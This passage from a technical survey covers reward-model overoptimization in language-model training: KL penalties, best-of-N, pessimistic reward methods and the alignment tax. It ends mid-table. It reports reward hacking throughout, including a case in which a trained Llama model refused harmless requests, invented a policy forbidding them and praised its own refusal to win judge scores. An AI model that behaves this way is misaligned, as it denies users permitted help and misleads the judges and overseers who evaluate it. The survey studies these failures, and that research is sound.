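The same curve appears in direct alignment methods, which train on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward and found that the formula fit them with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which these methods often exploit, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

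### How far the preference data can take a model

The best distance should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all answers relevant, and the data consist of $M$ comparisons between pairs. If the KL divergence is at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

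$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit in $K$ arises because moving probability towards rare, excellent answers increases KL divergence. The limit in $M$ arises because the comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt, and the learner has no information about answers outside the comparisons. Its gain cannot exceed the expected advantage of the best of those $2pM$ answers, and this advantage grows very slowly with their number.

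With $\sigma=1$, $p=0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.9, and allowing a KL divergence above 7.6 would not raise this limit. With 100 times as many comparisons, the limit would be 4.9. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the permitted KL divergence with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. Unlike the theory's reward models, real ones generalise to answers that nobody compared. The theory also describes the best achievable gain, which levels off, so it does not explain why true reward falls when training goes too far.

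### Penalties that left reward hacking in place

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-standard design with language models as judges. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. The researchers then trained other language models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

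When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most of the models trained against them eventually reached the judge's maximum score while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B against their largest non-reasoning judge with KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and reward hacking occurred at every strength. This test covers only one judge and one trained model, but it agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier result.

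When the judges used in training reasoned before scoring, gold scores kept rising, but Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the Llama model had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored these answers highly. So did GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the model beat its reference opponent about 90% of the time at creative writing. Because a gold judge can also be hacked, a rising gold score is weaker evidence of improvement than a falling one is of hacking. Liu and colleagues tested the penalty only with judges that did not reason.

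### When a tiny KL divergence allows a huge proxy reward

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

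The construction shifts a little probability to extreme rewards. A policy can raise its average reward by about 10 by receiving at least 1,000 on 1% of answers, or at least a million on 0.001% of them. The rarer such rewards were in the starting model, the further this shift moves the policy from it. In the table, the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for the heavy tail and $e^{-t}$ for the light tail.

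| Shift in probability | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of answers to rewards above 1,000 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 0.001% of answers to rewards above 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the more extreme shift is over 500 times cheaper. Almost none of the answers change, so if the true reward has a light tail, its average stays close to that of the starting model. (A chi-squared penalty, another measure of distance, would charge about 100 for either heavy-tailed shift.)

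The outcome is much better if the errors have a light tail and are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then raises the true reward without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper bound. To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models on tens of thousands of random or generated texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but using the best one for 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

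Heavy tails are therefore more a danger for future rewards than an explanation of the hacking observed so far. They cannot explain the results of Liu and colleagues, whose judges never gave a score above 9. A more likely cause is that the judge's errors are related to quality, because the highest-scoring answers are often bad in ways that the judge overlooks. Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by elimination. If a proxy equals a Gaussian true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, a higher proxy score always predicts a higher true reward. If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises on average by half of any increase in the proxy score. Since the gold score fell in their experiments, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

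The theorem on heavy tails also proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that ordinary training may not find them, and that they cannot exist when the reward is bounded.

### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

Lambert reports that many developers have dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because rewards based on checked answers are harder to over-optimise and training runs have grown longer. The penalty may also hold the model back, because it penalises a correct method that the starting model rarely used as much as a trick that games the reward.

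Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested the removal directly in *Self-Aligned Reward*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In addition to rewarding correctness, one variant rewarded short answers and another rewarded answers that would be much less likely without the question. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of problems, on which the model scored 41.5% before this training.

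| Reward | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.6 | 52.8 |
| Correctness and dependence on the question | 54.1 | 53.3 |

The KL penalty made little difference in any row. It helped slightly with the reward for dependence on the question, a proxy that a model can exploit. Training a larger model on that proxy alone lowered its accuracy from 53% to 21%. However, the penalty had a strength of only 0.001 in these experiments, so removing it was a small change.

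In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with penalties from 0.05 to 1, and weaker penalties gave higher scores in the stable configurations. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from a penalty when they trained their reasoning judges, whose predicted scores they could compare with the gold judge's.

The penalty can still make training more stable, even when the reward has no flaws. In asynchronous training, one set of machines generates answers while another updates the model, so the model learns from answers that an older version of it produced. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on arithmetic puzzles, and training was unstable without a penalty. They implemented a weak penalty of 0.005 in four ways, two of which kept training stable.

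### Delaying a collapse caused by the reward

Some developers reward a model's own confidence when they can't check its answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four such rewards with a reward for passing programming tests. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters. With the test-based reward and no KL penalty, its accuracy remained at about 15% and its answers stayed long. With the confidence rewards, accuracy rose briefly, then declined as the model became equally sure of its right and wrong answers. It eventually wrote either very short answers or answers that filled the maximum length.

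They then added a KL penalty of 0.005. The table shows each run's highest accuracy during training and its final accuracy.

| Confidence reward | No penalty: peak, end | With penalty: peak, end |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2, 9.3 | 15.0, 13.0 |
| Token entropy | 16.6, 13.9 | 16.0, 12.7 |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1, 13.9 | 15.3, 14.2 |
| Probability disparity | 15.0, 13.3 | 15.9, 14.1 |

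The large difference for self-certainty is misleading because the result with the penalty comes from step 80 and the one without it from step 200. Jin and colleagues report that the penalty slowed the collapse with this reward but did not stop it. With token entropy, the penalty replaced overlong answers with very short ones and lowered final accuracy. The other two rewards gave slightly better final accuracy with the penalty, but answers still shrank from about 7,300 tokens (pieces of words) to about 1,200. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model could not offset rewards that kept driving the model away from it.

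### How the KL estimator changes what the model learns

These studies do not all train the same thing when they add "a KL penalty". An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from the answers that the model samples. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a sampled token under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. Two common estimators are

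$$\mathrm{K1}=-\log\rho,\qquad \mathrm{K3}=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

Both estimates are correct on average. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample and is never negative, so many developers prefer it. But training uses the estimate's gradient, the direction in which each parameter should change, and an estimate that is correct on average can have the wrong gradient.

Changing the model changes the average KL estimate by changing both the estimate for each sampled token and the probability of sampling that token. The training algorithm accounts only for the change in sampling if developers subtract the estimate from the reward, and only for the change in the token estimates if they put it in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that, when the model trains on its own fresh samples, only subtracting the K1 estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient of the KL divergence over whole answers.

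Suppose the model must choose between tokens A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 50%, and the current model gives it 10%. The penalty should push A's score up, back towards the reference model. The third column gives the average push in this example, and the last column gives what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained language models on fresh samples.

| Estimator | Position | Average push on A's score | Training |
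|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | +0.20 | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | +0.40 | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. With K3 in the reward, it can push the model away from the reference. With K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, the penalty pushes in the right direction but with a different strength, because it follows the gradient of the token-by-token KL divergence with the two models' roles reversed.

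Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward performed better than K3 in the loss at a penalty of 0.05. Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 16% and 4% higher, respectively. These are relative gains, not percentage points.

This makes values of $\beta$ hard to compare across studies. Han and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both put the penalty in the loss, where its effect depends on the estimator. The penalties they used made little difference, but an exact KL penalty of the same nominal strength might have behaved differently. Gao and colleagues got their result with a different algorithm, so the agreement between these studies does not depend on one implementation.

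### Preserving existing skills

Evidence on forgetting is more favourable to staying close, though not necessarily to the KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy given answers. At similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier skills. With either method, forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task.

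Reinforcement learning tends to keep the KL divergence from the starting model small even without a penalty, because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, solves it by method B 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Keeping only the correct answers, in their existing proportions, gives perfect accuracy at a KL divergence of 1.2. Copying demonstrations that all use method B also gives perfect accuracy, but at a KL divergence of 4.6.

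Other results fit this account. In the programming experiments by Jin and colleagues, the model trained on test results without a penalty kept its accuracy on competition mathematics at about 28% late in training. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, a stronger penalty lowered scores on science questions after training on mathematics. But mathematics training may improve the reasoning that science questions require, so these scores may not measure forgetting alone.

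Developers can also return part of the way to the starting model after training. Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did this by interpolating the weights of image classifiers:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{start}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}}.$$

The interpolated model is the starting model at $\alpha=0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha=1$. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, interpolation raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. On five related collections with different kinds of images, it improved on earlier methods by 4 to 6 points. Staying closer to the starting model therefore improved accuracy on both the kind of data used for fine-tuning and shifted data.

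Both can improve if the starting and fine-tuned models make different mistakes. Suppose the starting model scores the correct label 3 points above the wrong one on one image and 1 point below it on another, while the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below on the first image and 3 points above on the second. Each model classifies one image correctly. If averaging the weights also averages these scores, as it does exactly in a linear model, the combined model scores the correct label 1 point higher on both images. Large networks are not linear, so this works only when the two models are similar enough that averaging their weights roughly averages their scores.

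Interpolation needs no further training, and developers can compare several values of $\alpha$ on held-out data to choose one. The image classifiers learned from correct labels, so their gains come from preserving useful knowledge and are weak evidence of whether interpolation would limit reward hacking.

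## Does distrusting uncertain reward scores give better answers?

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without fine-tuning the language model. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Raising N, the only setting, makes the method less cautious because a larger sample includes more answers that the language model rarely writes.

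The three-answer example from the discussion of KL penalties shows the effect. The reward model correctly scores the plain answer 1 and the good answer 2, but it gives 5 to a worthless trick that appears once in 1,000 answers. Best-of-N returns the trick whenever it is in the sample, and the plain answer only when all N answers are plain.

| N | Share of the trick | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
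|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| 38 | 3.7% | 2.09 | 1.91 |
| 512 | 40% | 3.20 | 1.20 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 4.95 | 0.03 |

A few dozen samples almost always include a good answer. Beyond that, more samples mainly add chances to draw the trick, so true reward rises and then falls, as it did when Gao and colleagues trained models against a proxy. Best-of-N peaks at 1.91, far above the 1.18 that the best KL penalty reached on the same example. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 5 gives the trick no more advantage than a score of 2.1, whereas the size of the overestimate matters a lot under a KL penalty.

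### What limits every selection method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how well any such method can do with an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on answers from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They measure coverage by

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

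For a policy that always gives the same answer, this coefficient is 1 divided by the starting model's probability of giving that answer. It is 10 if the starting model gives the answer 10% of the time and 1,000 if it gives it 0.1% of the time.

Regret is the amount by which a method's true reward falls short of that of a good comparison policy $\pi^*$. For every method and any coverage limit $C$ from 16 up to the highest possible coefficient, there is a problem within that limit where the method's regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. This is because rare answers barely affect the reward model's mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$. An answer with probability $1/C$ contributes $1/C$ of its squared error to $\varepsilon^2$, so its score can be off by as much as $\varepsilon\sqrt C$. For example, a reward model with a typical error of 0.01 can be wrong by a full point about an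 answer that appears once in 10,000 samples.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, provided that N is large enough for the coverage. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because it is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. With the best N, the bound is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for fixed coverage, whereas the lower limit for all methods is of order $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The gap is real, since for every N there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N loses about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

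Best-of-N comes close to the lower limit when the largest ratio $\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over all answers is bounded, as well as the average ratio. When answers are simply right or wrong, and $\pi^*$ gives only right answers in the same proportions as the starting model, both ratios equal 1 divided by the starting model's probability of a right answer. In theory, a well-chosen N should therefore be hard to beat on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

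### A penalty on poor coverage

Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-1\right)^2\right]=\tfrac12\,(C^{\pi}-1).$$

It therefore charges the new policy for its own coverage coefficient. The reward model's average error on the new policy's answers is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, so the penalty grows with the amount by which the scores could be wrong. This makes it a form of pessimism, even though nobody estimates the error of any individual score. The best policy under this penalty, with strength $\beta$, is

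$$\pi(y|x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and the threshold $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer's weight grows in proportion to its score above the threshold, not exponentially. In the three-answer example, a strength of 0.1 gives an average true reward of 1.92, with the trick at 4%. The strength still matters, because at 0.003 the policy gives nothing but the trick.

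The algorithm samples from this policy without any training:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which $\max\{0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\}$ averages 1 over the sample.
3. Draw N more answers (the experiments reuse the first set) and accept each one above the threshold with probability $(\hat r-\lambda)/(R_{\max}-\lambda)$.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, the theoretical version returns a random answer, and the experiments fall back on best-of-N.

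Here N determines only how accurately the algorithm samples from a fixed policy. Once N exceeds roughly $R_{\max}/\beta$ times a logarithm, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}+\beta\,C^{\pi^*}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ makes all three terms equal to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$, which matches the lower limit up to a constant. Further samples cannot push the regret above this bound, but performance can still decline if it starts out better than the bound requires. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage and the reward model's error, which developers usually do not know.

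### Gains with weak reward models, losses with stronger ones

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the pessimistic method on mathematics and chemistry questions, using four language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion. Their tables use N = 8,192 for best-of-N and the best $\beta$ for the pessimistic method. The pessimistic method had higher average accuracy in 28 of the 44 comparisons, best-of-N was higher in 15, and the two tied in one.

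The result depended heavily on the reward model. Pessimism led in 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smallest reward models, but in only eight with the two largest. For example, when the language model Mistral-7B answered competition mathematics problems, best-of-N with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 20% relative to a single answer, while pessimism raised it by 10%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 102% and pessimism by 91%. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, and choosing the best $\beta$ favours the pessimistic method.

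Best-of-N often performs best at an N well below 8,192. Huang and colleagues describe pessimism and best-of-N as similar when best-of-N uses its best N, but they do not count how often pessimism also won that comparison. The similarity agrees with their theory for right-or-wrong answers. On these tasks, pessimism's main benefit is that developers do not need to know the N at which best-of-N starts to get worse.

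A plot of the scores of correct and incorrect answers to one typical school mathematics problem shows that the largest reward model's highest-scoring answers were all correct. With that model, a larger sample could only help, and caution was unnecessary.

### From reward-model ensembles to a single predictor

A chi-squared penalty lowers the score of every rare answer, even if the reward model scores it correctly. A lower confidence bound would be more precise, but it needs an estimate of the uncertainty in each score. An older approach trains several reward models and either combines their scores or lowers the scores of answers they disagree on. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues which found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They also consider ensembles impractical, because a good reward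 model costs about as much to train as a language model.

Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error that they all share. Suppose five reward models have learned from the same human comparisons that long answers are better. They will all give a long wrong answer a high score, and the small spread between their scores will make the high score look reliable.

Yu and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty with one reward model and one extra network. They adapt a technique for exploration in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations that a prediction network predicts badly. In their method, a bad prediction leads to a penalty:

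1. Run an answer through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the resulting internal activations, $T(x,y)$.
2. Train a predictor network $P$ to reproduce these activations on up to 5,000 answers that the language model gave to training problems. This needs no labels saying which answers are right.
3. For each new answer, use the predictor's squared error as a measure of unfamiliarity, and return the answer with the highest value of

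$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The reward scores and prediction errors are first rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model, an OpenAssistant reward model, and samples of up to 512 answers. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any sample size N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

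| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. Unlike the chi-squared method, it also clearly beat best-of-N at its best N, by 3.3 points. The 15.5% gain that Yu and colleagues highlight is a relative figure comparing the combination's peak accuracy with best-of-N's final accuracy. They also write that the combination's accuracy kept improving with N, but it fell 1.5 points from its peak.

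The table below shows how GSM8K accuracy varied with the weight on the penalty. A weight of 0 uses only the reward, and a weight of 1 uses only the penalty. The last column comes from a version whose predictor learned to imitate a random network instead of the reward model.

| Weight on the penalty | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 | Random target, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
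| 0.2 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 worked about equally well, so the weight does not need precise tuning on this test set. The random target helped much less at N = 512 and lowered peak accuracy, which suggests the penalty works because it measures unfamiliarity in features that the reward model uses. A more elaborate predictor fitted the training answers better but gave slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues think this predictor had also become good at predicting unusual answers, which made its errors less informative.

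### Why the penalty alone sometimes won

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model gave the best results. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, which made the reward model's scores unreliable. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 answers gave an accuracy of 1.7%, so giving the scores any weight was likely to lower accuracy.

That explains why the reward failed, but not what the penalty measured. The predictor was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems, so it could hardly recognise good reasoning on BigBench-Hard, but it may have recognised a familiar layout. The GSM8K prompt specifies a format for the final number. Yu and colleagues say that some answers with the right number don't follow this format, and that the penalty filters out many of them. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and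 badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Part of the gain may therefore come from formatting, and a simple format check might have produced that part as well.

The results also come from one small language model and a reward model that fails badly at large N. Yu and colleagues chose this reward model because it did better than two small alternatives, which also showed reward hacking. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, there was much less for caution to correct when the reward model was stronger, so the gains may be smaller with such models.

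The theory behind the method covers a simplified case in which answers are points with Gaussian coordinates, and the reward model is exactly right in some directions and arbitrarily wrong in others. The predictor's error measures how far an answer extends in the wrong directions. Under these assumptions, the penalty improves the expected true reward by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{\log N}$. But ordinary best-of-N also keeps improving in this setting, though more slowly, so the theorem does not reproduce the decline the method is meant to prevent.

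### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Another option is to build the caution into the reward model before anyone optimises against it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

$$\big[V_r(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n})-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\beta\,L(r).$$

$V_r$ is the average score that reward model $r$ gives to a policy's answers, and $L(r)$ is its error in predicting the recorded human preferences. At each step, best-of-n selects the answers that the current reward model scores highest, and training lowers their scores relative to those of ordinary answers. The $L(r)$ term counteracts this where the human comparisons support the high scores, so an overrated answer without such support should lose its advantage.

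They tested the method on summaries of online posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged each summary against a human-written one. The table shows win rates after reinforcement learning, with the KL divergence from the starting model in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

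Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking, but the pessimistic one did not. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic model lowered the win rate by almost 5 points. The policy trained with the pessimistic model alone performed well even though it moved far from the starting model, and a strong KL penalty would have prevented that movement.

The next table adds the other baselines, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the film-review task, a model must continue a review and make it positive. The score is the true reward because the classifier that assigns it also produced the training preferences.

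| Method | Summaries, win rate | Film reviews, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.6 | 89.6 |
| Best-of-N, ordinary reward | 32.0 | 90.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with KL penalty | 40.2 | 91.8 |
| DPO | 38.8 | 95.0 |
| RPO (DPO with an adversarial safeguard) | 34.0 | 93.5 |
| χPO (DPO with a chi-squared penalty) | 39.2 | 92.8 |
| Pessimistic reward, no KL penalty | 40.8 | 98.3 |

On summaries, the lead over reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is only 0.6 points, too small to count as evidence of improvement. The pessimistic method won between 50.1% and 72.0% of direct comparisons with the six other methods. The film-review result is clearer. A pessimistic reward model also improved best-of-N on summaries at every sample size tested, for example from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 samples. Xu and colleagues left inference-time pessimism out of the comparison because they were limited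 to 64 samples, far fewer than its developers had used.

### When optimism wins

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that neither optimism nor pessimism about reward scores should be the default, because the better choice depends on how the scores are distributed. It compares an optimistic rule, which weights each answer by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ as a KL penalty does, with a pessimistic rule, which uses the linear weight $1+\hat r/\lambda$. Both rules favour high scores more strongly when $\lambda$ is smaller. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that an answer scores within $u$ of the maximum is about $u^{1/\kappa}$.

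They call the distribution heavy-tailed when $\kappa$ is large, meaning that many answers score close to a fixed maximum. With $\kappa=5$, 63% of answers score above 0.9, compared with only one in 100,000 with $\kappa=0.2$. Kwa and colleagues instead used "heavy tail" to mean rare errors of unlimited size.

When high scores are common, selection can't improve the average score much, since it is already 0.83 at $\kappa=5$. Strong weighting then mostly magnifies the reward model's errors, so the pessimistic rule has the better regret bound. When high scores are rare, the linear weights are too weak to select them, and the optimistic rule has the better bound.

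Two details weaken the argument. First, the published formula for how much the optimistic rule magnifies errors is inaccurate when the weighting is strong. With $\kappa=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$, it gives a factor of 3.5, while an exact calculation gives 1.11. The pessimistic rule's factor is 1.02, so it is still safer, but by much less than the formula implies. Second, the linear rule is more cautious than the method it represents. It gives an answer scoring 1 at most twice the weight of an equally common answer scoring 0.5, whereas the threshold in Huang and colleagues' algorithm can exclude the lower-scoring answer.

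To choose between the rules, Hsu and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ separately for each prompt with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. It compares the $K$ highest scores with the next one down:

$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score. If the top four scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84, then with $K=3$ the estimate is 1.39. If they are 0.50, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.44, it is 0.07. The method then sets

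$$\alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}$$

and weights each answer by $[1+(\alpha-1)\hat r/\lambda]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. This is the exponential rule as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the linear rule at $\alpha=2$. With $\kappa_0=0.1$, the two sets of scores give an $\alpha$ of 1.93 and 1.43.

In tests with three language models and four reward models, the optimistic methods typically improved and then declined as the number of samples increased, up to 1,024, on both mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The pessimistic method stopped improving early. Hsu and colleagues report that their adaptive rule avoided the decline and reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic method. The results were similar on general instructions, where they used a second reward model in place of human judgement.

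The estimate of $\kappa$ is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, and the formula for $\alpha$ is a heuristic. The formula also uses only the reward model's scores. Many answers may score near the maximum because the question is easy and the answers are right, or because the reward model overrates a common mistake. The adaptive rule becomes equally cautious in both cases.

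## When does safety training cost a language model capability, and when does it not?

Safety training might teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests or admit its mistakes. Neither requires the model to get worse at algebra, but the same weights produce the refusals and the algebra, so an update that improves one can damage the other. Measurements of this effect on capability, called the alignment tax, range from the loss of half a model's accuracy to clear gains.

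### Early losses and their partial repair

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but RLHF lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension, translation from French and a test of common sense. Mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced these losses and worked better than a stronger KL penalty. The resulting model scored higher than GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still scored lower on translation and two reading tests.

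In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF made Anthropic's smaller models perform worse but gave its larger ones "alignment bonuses". These bonuses also depended on the prompt. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when the prompt contained only the question, but about as well as before when it also contained worked examples. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better understanding of what kind of answer is wanted, which worked examples also provide.

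Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured how a model's capabilities changed during training. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own best-of-N answers. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while performance on common sense improved at first and then declined.

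They then compared ways of preserving the old skills, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and averaging the weights of the models before and after RLHF. Each method has a setting that controls its strength, and varying that setting produces a trade-off curve between reward and retained skill. All the methods preserved skills but reduced reward, and weight averaging had a better curve than nearly all the others.

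Replaying pretraining text during RLHF, which had helped InstructGPT, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues think this is because the replayed text still covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

They think averaging works because a network can often use several different features, or internal signals, for the same task, and any one of them may fail on a given input. The models before and after RLHF rely on partly different features, so their average can draw on more of them. Averaging should help most in layers where both tasks need similar features. In their experiments, averaging the lower layers, which represent more basic properties of words, improved both the reward and the other skills. They therefore developed a version with a separate averaging ratio for each block of layers,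 which improved the trade-off further. The supporting theory covers a simplified classifier, not a full language model.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found much larger losses in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They fine-tuned existing reasoning models with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, in which the same short thought precedes every refusal, and a sample from SafeChain, in which long reasoning about the question comes first. The table shows results for s1.1-32B, with accuracy averaged over two sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

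| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
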